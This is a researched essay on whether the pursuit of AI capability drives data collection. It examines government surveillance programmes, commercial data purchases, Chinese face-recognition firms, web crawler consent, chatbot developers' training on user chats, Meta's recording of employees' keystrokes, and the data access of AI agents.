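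According to DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), the agency wanted the system to increase the information available to analysts tenfold, give warnings within an hour of a triggering event, and cover at least 90 per cent of known past foreign terrorist attacks with its patterns. One component project, Genisys, would let analysts search many databases as if they were one. Another would extract links between people, places and events from ordinary text such as news reports. DARPA planned to spend 3.9 million dollars in 2003 on technology to protect privacy in Genisys, compared with 7 million on Genisys itself.

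The researchers generated billions of artificial transactions instead of collecting the private records that the finished system would have needed. They hid the activity of a team playing terrorists among these transactions to see whether the tools could find it. DARPA assured Congress that its tests used only artificial data or intelligence that the government had obtained lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003), the lawfully obtained data included information about Americans, and DARPA also tried some tools on information from prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

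The attacks and the wish for better analysis both played a part. Some of the component research dated from 1996, so that wish was older than the attacks. The office's programmes cost 80 million dollars in the 2001 budget year, and DARPA requested 137.5 million for 2003, the first budget it drew up after the attacks. The threat evidently made the work easier to fund.

Opposition to Total Information Awareness grew in late 2002, and in early 2003 Congress threatened to cut off its funding unless the government explained the programme by 20 May. DARPA reported on time and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, because the old name had led some people to think the system would keep dossiers on citizens. The agency proposed no changes to the law and accepted that existing law might rule out using the tools on some kinds of data.

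That summer, the public learned that the same office was planning an online market where people could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned, and in September Congress ended the funding. "The lights are out," Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, told reporters, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) closed DARPA's Information Awareness Office but exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which were described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA* reported that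 DARPA also kept eight of the office's projects, mostly on translation and war games. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the magazine that Congress's vote would drive government data mining "underground".

Sobel was at least partly right. *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) reports that two main components of the program moved to a research unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The core architecture became "Basketball", and a set of tools for anticipating attacks became "Topsail". Congress had stopped a plan to search Americans' private records before it began, but work on the search software continued.

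### The telephone records programme

The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, by contrast, began as an emergency response to the September 11 attacks, which President Bush authorised in secret in October 2001. From 2006 the NSA relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government ask a special court for records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court ordered certain phone companies to hand over nearly all their call records, and renewed its orders about every 90 days. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years in a database. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, later reported that trained analysts could search it.

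An NSA analyst started with a phone number that the agency suspected of a link to terrorism, then looked up every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on for up to three steps. If each phone adds 75 new contacts, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third about 422,000. The NSA used only around 300 starting numbers in 2012. It collected everyone's records because it could not know in advance which phones a future suspect would have called.

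This method needs a large database and a fast search, but no machine learning. The NSA did want the capability to find a suspect's contacts, but it started the programme in response to the attacks and didn't need a new kind of analysis to justify it. The case is therefore weak evidence that the pursuit of AI drives data collection, and better evidence that an agency can overestimate how useful bulk data will be.

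The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court orders. In January 2014 the board recommended that the government end it. A majority of its members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. They also could not identify any threat to the United States where the records had changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him anyway.

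Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. Brand argued that the number of attacks already stopped was too narrow a measure, because the records might be valuable in a future emergency. Companies reason the same way when they keep old customer records in case they become useful. The argument is hard to refute, because records that have never helped could still help later.

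Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. Under the new system, phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could request the records of a suspect's contacts up to two steps away. In 2018 the agency deleted everything it had gathered this way after finding that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in 2020. The board later reported that the system cost about 100 million dollars over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have.

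The history only partly fits the idea of a ratchet. The collection continued for about fourteen years although it achieved little, as we would expect of a ratchet. But Congress reversed it while there was still a threat of terrorism.

### Buying what a warrant would otherwise protect

Although the programme has ended, agencies can still get bulk records about Americans by buying them. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) argues that these purchases now amount to the kind of bulk collection that made Section 215 controversial, on a far larger scale.

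The fullest official account of how American intelligence agencies buy commercial data comes from a panel that advised the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 agencies. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022) delivered its report in secret in January 2022, and ODNI released most of it in June 2023. The agencies buy from data brokers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which combine public records with data from shops, apps and websites. Some of the location and browsing data comes from code inside phone apps or from the auctions that place online advertisements, so intelligence agencies now get data from part of the system that advertisers built to predict clicks.

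The panel listed purchases that range from the mundane to the very intrusive:

- The Department of Homeland Security used a subscription to a database of academic papers to find foreign researchers in the United States with undisclosed ties to their countries' militaries.
- It also used a Thomson Reuters service called CLEAR to check who people were and where they lived.
- The FBI had a contract for alerts about posts on social media.
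- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) paid another agency to buy location data from smartphones around the world, including phones in the United States.

The DIA separated the American location data from the rest, and its staff needed approval from lawyers and senior officials to search it. They received approval five times in two and a half years. The panel's example shows that an agency can hold data and seldom search it, although other agencies may have looser procedures.

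Location data usually comes without names, but this protects people very little. In 2019 New York Times journalists obtained 50 billion location records from 12 million phones and, using some public information, began identifying the owners within minutes. They tracked President Trump's movements through the phone of one of his Secret Service agents. The Record reported that Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said some commercial data is so revealing that if the agency had collected it by traditional means, "we'd keep it in a safe".

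American agencies usually need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history, because the Supreme Court held in Carpenter v. United States (2018) that such a demand is a search under the Constitution. The agencies argue that buying the data is different because the seller gives it up willingly. Their own rules also define information as publicly available if any member of the public could subscribe to it or buy it, which gives a broker's file on millions of people's movements roughly the same status as a newspaper.

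The rules even encourage agencies to buy data. The CIA must use the least intrusive method that will get the intelligence it needs, and its guidelines generally place publicly available information in the least intrusive category. The panel noted that buying a file on a large population may invade privacy more than watching one suspect.

The panel thought the kind of data that counted as public information had changed, though the category itself had not. When President Reagan signed the main order governing intelligence work in 1981, public information meant things like the phone book and the New York Times. People could choose an unlisted number and mostly stay out of the newspaper. Hardly anyone can stay out of brokers' files, and the panel noted that the government would never have been allowed to compel billions of people to carry tracking devices. The collection norm therefore changed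 without any change to the written rule. British agencies asked Parliament to put public datasets under lighter rules, while in the United States the lighter rules already covered whatever companies began to sell.

The agencies didn't know how much data they were buying. The panel's first recommendation was to catalogue the purchases, since earlier attempts based on purchasing records had failed. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, stressed that the agencies also could not say what they did with the data. According to Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, ODNI published its first report on the purchases in September 2026, with statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. The report covers only the intelligence agencies, but much of the buying takes place elsewhere,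 for example at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose staff have access to phone location data, according to a leaked list of tools that Cushing (2026) summarised.

### What language models add

Investigators combined datasets long before language models existed. Software such as Palantir's Gotham could link a travel record to a bank record and reveal a person's routines and associates. These tools generally needed a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number, and someone had to sort the information into categories first.

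A language model can work directly on posts, transcripts and reports. Suppose a nurse complains about night shifts on a forum under a false name, and mentions a town, a breed of dog and an unusual specialism. The forum posts share no identifier with the nurse's professional profile, but a model can link the two by comparing such details. Just Security cites studies in which models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some people in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

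Models also let an analyst search for a trait instead of a person. An analyst might ask which people in a dataset are likely to attend a protest against ICE or organise one against abortion, and the model would infer the answer from what they have written, even if none of them has mentioned such plans. DARPA was trying to extract connections from unstructured text in 2002, but its project looked only for kinds of relationship that researchers had to specify or train it to recognise.

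These abilities make stored data more valuable. If an analyst can read 200 posts an hour, a million posts take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and few agencies would buy them. If a model can sort the posts overnight and leave the analyst 500 to check, the purchase looks worthwhile. These abilities also change what counts as sensitive. ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data people regard as harmless can raise serious privacy concerns when agencies combine it with more sophisticated tools.

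The models also make mistakes. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. An analyst may still act on a doubtful match, because ignoring a correct warning is worse for a career than following a false one. A person wrongly flagged may never learn why an official refused them a visa or searched them at the border.

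Poor accuracy doesn't necessarily weaken the demand for data, because agencies usually respond to false alarms by adding another source, as the arithmetic for Total Information Awareness suggests. But better models could reduce data purchases if they let an agency learn from one dataset what used to require three.

### Has AI increased the purchases?

There are several hints that the pursuit of AI has led American agencies to collect more data, but no good direct evidence. The 2022 panel named training AI models as a possible use of commercial data, but did not identify an agency that had bought data for that purpose. The panel also quoted ODNI's 2019 strategy for using machines in intelligence, which called for AI that could relate information from every source, including open ones. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, argued in *Scaling the Use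 of Publicly Available Information Across the US Government* (2025) that buying data centrally would help prepare it for AI models.

These are reasons an agency might buy more data, but purchasing documents would be better evidence that it had. In the most relevant one, ODNI asked companies to build a single system through which the agencies could buy and use commercial data. The notice on BidNet Direct (2025), a site for government contracts, criticized separate purchases in which vendors often sold different agencies the same or similar data. Unlike the reasons above, the stated aim was to stop paying twice. Cheaper and easier access could still lead the agencies to use more data.

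The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The DIA was already receiving phone location data by January 2021, and the press had reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app. Both came well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Language models can help explain why agencies keep buying data or buy more of it, but they can't explain why agencies started.

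A dispute in early 2026 is the strongest sign of what officials now want to do with the data. According to a New York Times report cited in Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the company's models to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for anything the law allows, so it may have been defending its discretion more than a particular plan. The request shows that the Pentagon was interested in analysing such data, but not that it bought more of it.

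### China: state data and commercial AI

Studies of China have measured the effects of a state collecting a great deal of data and sharing it with companies. Chinese police forces have video from dense networks of street cameras, and they hire private firms to supply face recognition. The firms often get access to the video to do this work, and they can use it to train their software.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether this access helps the firms develop products for ordinary customers. They collected records of Chinese face-recognition firms, the firms' contracts with public security agencies, and the software the firms had registered with the government. They sorted the software by intended customer, separating systems for police checkpoints from those for shops or office doors.

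Any government contract brings a firm money, contacts and prestige, which could all lead to more products. The economists therefore compared contracts that gave access to a lot of data with contracts that gave access to little. They measured access by the police's capacity to collect surveillance video. For example, if firms hired by police with few cameras released two more commercial products after the contract than before, and firms hired by police with many cameras released five more, the extra three would be the effect of the data. In the real records, firms with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms with data-scarce ones.

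This is probably because data is non-rival, so a firm can reuse a model trained on police video, and sometimes the video itself, in a product for shopping centres. So people who walked past a street camera helped improve a commercial product, and they had no more say in it than Ann has when Bob sells his data.

The comparison is careful, but the economists could not see which files each firm received, so they inferred access from the number of cameras. Cities with many cameras may differ in other ways, such as giving firms harder problems to solve. The number of registered products is also a poor measure of their quality.

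A companion study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), looked at why local governments buy the technology. It combined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest, such as protests. In the quarter after unrest, local authorities bought more face recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras. The firms that won the contracts produced about 49 per cent more software in the next two years than before, for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

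The economists also tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Governments buy the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. The economists instead used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in face recognition than it did elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, because a government that buys face recognition may also be adding police or arresting organisers. The records of unrest also come from news coverage, which is incomplete in a country with heavy censorship.

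Events in China followed a different order from the one in the general claim. Local governments wanted control, and fear of unrest led them to buy cameras and software together. The firms became more capable partly as a by-product of this data collection. Better face recognition makes each camera more useful, which should strengthen the case for installing more. The studies don't isolate this last effect, because governments bought both cameras and software after the same unrest.

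## How did AI developers move from public web pages to private chats and keystrokes?

The Chinese firms improved their software with video the police had already collected. Chatbot companies started with public web text. They have since added their customers' conversations, and some now want recordings of people at work and access to the contents of phones and browsers.

### Web pages

A crawler starts with a list of addresses, copies each page and adds any links it finds there to the list. Search engines have relied on crawlers since the 1990s. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has copied hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Developers have built much of their training data from these copies. Organisations began copying the web for other reasons, and the pursuit of AI gave the copies a new use.

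Site owners can use robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994, to tell particular crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. A newspaper can admit Googlebot, which gathers pages for Google's search engine, and turn away GPTBot, which gathers them for OpenAI. A crawler's operator has no legal duty to comply. The big search engines do so anyway, partly because sites would otherwise try to trick or obstruct their crawlers. An owner can also forbid AI training in the site's terms of service. Courts may enforce such terms, but most crawlers ignore them.

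Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, studied how these instructions had changed on 14,000 sites. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each of three public collections that developers use for training, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. This gave them about 3,950 sites after removing duplicates, and they added 10,000 more at random. Using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, they read each site's robots.txt and terms month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as closed if it barred the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive from every page.

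Closed sites supplied about 1 per cent of the text in the three collections in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose within a year from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and among the largest news sites it rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent. The increase came directly after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers separate names, which let site owners block them specifically. Longpre and colleagues do not assume that owners had consented before then, and an owner who had never heard of AI training could hardly have forbidden it.

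The table shows how much of the text on C4's largest sites was off limits to each crawler in April 2024.

| Crawler | Share of text on sites that barred it completely |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google, for search | 1.0% |

Google's two rows are the most useful, because the same company copies the same pages for different purposes. Site owners barred its AI crawler from about ten times as much text as its search crawler, so most of them were objecting to the new use rather than the copying itself. Nissenbaum's theory would predict this, since a search engine sends readers to the site, whereas a chatbot may answer their question without doing so. The gaps between AI developers are probably weaker evidence of what owners think, because an owner has to name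 each crawler, and many seem to have named OpenAI's and left out the others.

Longpre and colleagues projected that by April 2025 the closed share would rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points across all the text, and by 7 to 11 points among the largest sites. They assumed the 2023 and 2024 trend would continue, though it may have slowed once the owners who cared most had acted. The audit also measured what owners asked for, not what crawlers did.

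Site owners also did not always write the text they host. A forum can block crawlers and then sell its members' posts to a developer. King and colleagues cite a press report that Google had licensed Reddit data, and they found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all say they license data for training. The owners' stricter rules may therefore have done more to set a price for the text than to give its writers a say in how it is used.

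Longpre and colleagues also compared the text in the collections with what people ask chatbots to do, and found that much of the text may be a poor match. A developer can find closer matches in its users' conversations, which are already on its own servers.

### Conversations with chatbots

King and colleagues chose their six developers because all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. By some estimates, the companies had nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They then opened a new account with each chatbot to collect any other documents a new user would see. They labelled the contents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels. They avoided using language models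 for the labelling because the models make mistakes.

This was hard work even for trained researchers, because OpenAI alone had six relevant documents and nearly every company described some practices only in secondary pages. The table lists the main findings.

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on teenagers' chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Yes | Probably |
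| Anthropic | Yes, since its 2025 change | No | No, accepts adults only |
| Google | Yes | No | Only if the teenager opts in |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on one notice in its chatbot, Nova. The three "probably" entries are inferences. King and colleagues reasoned that a company probably trains on children's chats if it accepts users from the age of 13 and doesn't mention treating them differently. King and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether Amazon accepts teenagers at all. Their main finding, that four of the six companies appear to use children's chats, counts one company that asks permission first and three whose policies don't address the question. That omission is itself a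 problem, because parents could not find the answer in the policies either.

The companies marked "no" for retention limit how long they keep ordinary chats, but all six appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate misuse or check quality.

Chats can reveal personal details that formal records may leave out. A medical record may show that someone has HIV, while a conversation about treatment may also show that the person caught it by injecting drugs. Of the six developers, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. People sometimes read the chats too. Contractors working for Meta told Business Insider that they routinely saw information identifying users, and its reporters identified at least one person from the material.

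Some companies combine chats with data from their other services. Microsoft said it trains on data from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with its advertisements. Meta said it uses posts, photos and captions, but not private messages.

King and colleagues recorded the policies at a single moment, so their study can't show that most of these companies had loosened their rules. OpenAI had trained on chats by default from the start, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*. Anthropic is a better test of whether norms changed, because it had promised not to do this.

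### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic announced the change on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, writing that it would help deliver "even more capable, useful AI models". The company said users' data would make its chatbot, Claude, better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and help detect scams and other abuse more accurately, with fewer false alarms about harmless conversations.

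The new terms covered the free version of Claude and the two paid versions for individuals, including when people used them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic exempted business customers, as is usual, and also governments, educational institutions and developers who connect their own software to its models.

Anthropic also extended the time it keeps chats from users who allow training to five years, up from the standard 30 days set in its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*. The change applies only to new chats and old ones that the user resumes, and Anthropic does not use deleted chats in future training.

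The company presented all this as a choice and told users they were always in control of the setting. Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window, which The Decoder described as having a large black "Accept" button, a small switch that allowed training and was already on, and a faint "Not now". Anyone who pressed the large button without noticing the switch agreed to both the terms and the training. The Decoder called this a dark pattern, a design that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make. It also pointed out that under European law a box ticked in advance does not count as consent. The Decoder gave the deadline for choosing as 28 September, while Anthropic's page gives 8 October. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue.

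Commentators disagree on whether Anthropic's pop-up about chat data is an opt-in or an opt-out. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*, published in July 2026, calls it an opt-in, presumably because Anthropic asked everyone. University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) describes a requirement to opt out. The starting position of the switch matters more than the label. If 70 out of 100 people press "Accept" without reading the pop-up, Anthropic gets all 70 people's chats if the switch starts on and none of them if it starts off.

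This case fits the general claim well because Anthropic had a stricter rule, gave capability as a reason for dropping it, and still had the new rule almost a year later. But its announcement contains no estimate of how much the chats would improve Claude. Anthropic had also been competing with OpenAI and Google under the old rule, so it evidently did not need most of its users' chats to build a leading model, though it may have judged that it needed them to keep up.

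### The developers' case, and the settings they offer

Developers argue that a model needs exposure to the problems people actually have. OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that sharing their content makes its models more accurate, more generally capable and safer. According to King and colleagues, Microsoft adds that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. These claims are reasonable, since public text rarely shows whether an answer satisfied the person who asked, and programmers' reactions did improve Cursor's suggestions.

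Chat records can help Anthropic detect abuse. If a fraudster uses Claude to write scam emails, the company can learn from the record how to recognise the next attempt. But this requires only the suspicious chats, for which Anthropic already has a separate rule. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve those systems, even if the user has opted out of training. Abuse detection is therefore a good reason to keep flagged chats but a weaker reason to train on everyone's chats by default.

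OpenAI has a similar exception for Daybreak, a programme it opens to some users for sensitive security work. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that the company may train on these sessions even when the user has turned training off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks.

Users have some control, but how much varies considerably by company. The table shows the controls for personal accounts in the second half of 2026, according to OpenAI, Tom's Guide and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

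| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default | How to stop it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | One switch | If the user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" | The user loses saved history and some features |
| Claude | Yes, if the user left the switch on | One switch | Anthropic may use flagged chats for safety systems |
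| Copilot | Yes | One switch | Microsoft never trains on uploaded files |
| Meta AI | Yes | No simple way in the US; an objection form in the EU and UK | Chats also help choose advertisements in most countries |
| Grok | Yes | One switch in Grok, another in X | Turning off one leaves the other on |

Turning off training affects only later conversations and doesn't remove what a model has already learned from someone's chats. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok also have a temporary or private mode. Google, for example, deletes these chats after 72 hours and doesn't use them for training.

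Some changes have given users more control. In August 2024, ABC News' *One Tech Tip* told personal users of Copilot that they could not opt out and could only delete their chats. Microsoft now offers a switch for opting out. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default in April 2024, the same period given in Google (2024), and still did in May 2026. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from a digital rights group, argues that people should always be able to opt out, which Americans who use Meta AI still can't easily do.

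By late 2026 the leading American developers had settled on much the same rule: they train on consumers' chats unless the consumers object, but not on business customers' chats. Anthropic was the last of the six developers in King's study to adopt it. Meanwhile, website owners were withdrawing the permission that operators of web crawlers had taken for granted.

### Recording people at work

Meta's Model Capability Initiative recorded how people carry out tasks on a computer, a kind of record that web pages and chats do not contain. The software captured employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, along with occasional pictures of their screens. It ran in a fixed list of applications and websites, including Gmail. When staff worried about this, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested that they avoid checking personal email on a work computer, according to Platformer.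 Bosworth also told them they could not opt out on a company laptop.

The order of events supports Meta's stated reason, because the belief that agents needed such data came well before the collection. In 2024 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told an interviewer that the biggest obstacle to many new abilities was a lack of data, and that there was no store of good data for training agents. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for 14.3 billion dollars in June 2025 and put Wang in charge of its most advanced AI work. It told staff about the recording ten months later.

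Recording staff also has a technical advantage over copying public videos. Standard Intelligence had 11 million hours of screen recordings but needed a second model to work out which keys and buttons people were pressing, while Meta's software recorded the keys directly. If 10,000 employees each spent 1,500 hours a year in the listed applications, Meta would gather 15 million hours of data annually.

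Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews or for any purpose besides training. Business Standard summarised other objections from staff, who feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that Meta would use the results to replace them. In his memo, Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

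Meta did not record its staff in Europe, where Platformer reports that privacy law and worker protections prevent this kind of tracking. The company wanted the same agents on both sides of the Atlantic, so the law is the most likely reason it left out European staff.

By early June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme. Meta responded by letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Zuckerberg defended the programme at a company meeting, arguing that models improve by watching skilled people work (Quartz, 2026). The petition later passed 1,800 signatures, and its organisers demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

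The recording stopped for a different reason, a security failure. On 18 June an employee found that anyone in the company could read the data, and Meta's first attempt to fix this failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. The data included private conversations. Meta paused the programme within days, and *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the decision on 22 June. One employee told colleagues that there was no sign of malicious access but was angry that Meta had not secured the data as promised.

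Two months of protest had won short pauses and the chance to ask for an exemption, while a security failure stopped the recording in less than a week. The protest is probably part of the reason Meta says participation would be optional if the programme returned. By mid-September, Meta had not said how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained a model on them. Suspending the programme would not undo any such training.

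Other developers have sought similar material from contractors. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors, through the company Handshake AI, to upload real presentations, spreadsheets and other work from their previous jobs (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). The contractors had to remove confidential material first.

Unlike Meta's employees, these contractors chose to hand over each file. But the files also concern former employers, colleagues and customers, who had no part in the decision. A former hospital manager might delete patients' names from a spreadsheet but leave in their wards, ages and admission dates, which could be enough for a neighbour to recognise someone. This is the same problem as Bob's data revealing something about Ann, except that here the contractor decides what is safe to share.

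### What AI agents can see

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, so it needs to see much of what the user sees. To move a dental appointment, for example, the agent has to read the calendar, find the dentist in the contacts, log in to the surgery's website, read the free times on the screen and perhaps send a message. A chatbot that only answers questions needs none of this access.

Google says Gemini may collect call and message logs, contacts, the names of installed apps and the contents of the screen from a user's phone. Gemini Spark, an agent that can work through a remote browser, also handles the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. These cookies show a site that the user has already entered a password, so anyone who obtains them may be able to act as that user. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes, such as buying things or sharing data unexpectedly, and advises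 users to supervise it closely.

Most of this access is consistent with data minimisation because the agent needs it to do its job. The company's later use of the data is harder to judge. When Gemini operates an Android app, it takes screenshots that can include anything the app displays. If Keep Activity is on, trained reviewers look at them and Google uses them to improve its services. Meta also took pictures of its employees' screens, but those showed a person at work rather than an agent.

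Google's Gemini Spark agent works only when the Keep Activity setting is on, and turning the setting off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace. The same setting allows Google to train its models on the saved activity, so anyone who wants the agent has to permit both the saving and the training. To finish a long task, an agent needs a record of what it has done, but Google could keep that record without training on it.

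In some respects Google is more restrained. It doesn't use audio or video from live conversations with Gemini for training unless the user turns this on. It stores a user's location only as a general area containing at least 1,000 people, and it says it does not use Gemini chats to choose ads.

According to PolitiFact, a lawsuit in California alleges that in October 2025 Google gave Gemini access by default to the contents of people's Gmail, Chat and Meet, whereas users previously had to allow it. When a PolitiFact reporter asked Gemini to summarise an email, the app first requested permission. This is evidence against the claim that Google turned on access for everyone, but a single test can't show how Google had set up other accounts.

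OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on extra material from the user's working environment. Opting out of training in ChatGPT doesn't change this setting, so a programmer who has opted out there may wrongly believe that the opt-out covers everything.

Agents also read what other people have sent to the user. Google acknowledges that when someone asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact, Gemini processes that contact's data too. The contact may have turned off every training setting in their account, but they cannot control the recipient's settings.

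## Is the pursuit of capability the cause, or would the data be collected anyway?

Meta wanted agents that could use a computer before it began recording its staff, and Anthropic wanted a more capable Claude before it began training on consumers' chats. That order doesn't prove that the pursuit of capability caused either practice. Both companies also wanted revenue, worked under lenient American law, and could draw on computing power that the technology industry had already built.

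### Revenue as the real motive

Perhaps companies collect data because it earns money, and talk about better AI because that sounds more appealing. This argument is strongest for advertising. Once Meta started using people's chats with its assistant to choose advertisements, the chats were worth money to it whether or not the assistant improved.

In advertising, revenue and capability can hardly conflict, since a system that predicts clicks better also earns more. Zuboff's prediction imperative is both a commercial pressure and a technical aim. King and colleagues similarly describe chatbot developers as racing to improve their models and win market share, without saying which matters more.

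The companies in the study make money in different ways. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, Microsoft from software, Amazon from shopping and cloud computing, and Anthropic from subscriptions and business customers. All of them appear to train on consumers' chats by default, so advertising revenue can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers chose members of an industry group for leading AI developers, so every company they studied was ambitious, and the study can't show whether less ambitious companies would have done the same.

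### Did the data come first?

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues that data collection led to AI rather than the reverse. Whittaker, who worked at Google for 13 years, told TIME that the winners of the surveillance business had used their resources to repackage such technologies as "intelligence". On this view, companies gathered data about people to sell advertising and later found a use for it in AI.

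*Meredith Whittaker's speech on winning the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024) argues that the Clinton administration put no restrictions on commercial surveillance in the 1990s, although its own agencies had warned about the risks to privacy. Advertising then made a few companies rich in data and computing power. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, it became clear around 2012 that existing AI methods worked much better with more of both, and the big technology companies moved quickly to hire the people who could use them.

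In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) concluded that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from these concentrated resources rather than fundamental scientific breakthroughs. In her later speech, partly reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), she describes today's AI as having grown "out of this toxic model".

Some of the evidence favours Whittaker's account. The largest companies had stores of consumer data long before the race to build chatbots. Beraja and colleagues also found that gaining access to police video in China led firms to develop more commercial software, which fits this account.

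However, the account works better for computing power than for data. Whittaker points out that developers without a cloud business usually rent computing power from a company that has one. But developers trained their language models mostly on public web pages, and records of what people clicked on or bought probably added little.

Whittaker's account also cannot explain why companies collect data that nobody had before, such as Meta's recordings of its staff. Anthropic had no advertising business, but it still dropped its rule against training on chats without permission. Both companies were pursuing AI capability before they collected the data. Whittaker may be right about how large-scale AI began, but the resulting models have since given companies reasons to collect data that advertisers never needed.

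### Threats and lenient law

Security threats explain much of the data governments collect. The NSA began gathering phone records because of the September 11 attacks, and Chinese local authorities bought more cameras after protests. Both could have happened without any ambition to build AI. But security threats don't explain why Britain's code of practice can treat the same data more leniently when an agency uses it to train a model, or why companies collect data for chatbots.

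Lenient law is a more serious rival explanation for data collection by companies. King and colleagues describe a "regulatory vacuum" in the United States, where developers face few barriers to copying web pages or training on chats. Even California's privacy act, which they consider the strongest of the state laws, doesn't prohibit collecting personal data. It mainly gives residents rights over data that a company already holds, such as the right to correct it. If companies always collect whatever the law allows, the pursuit of capability explains little about how much they collect.

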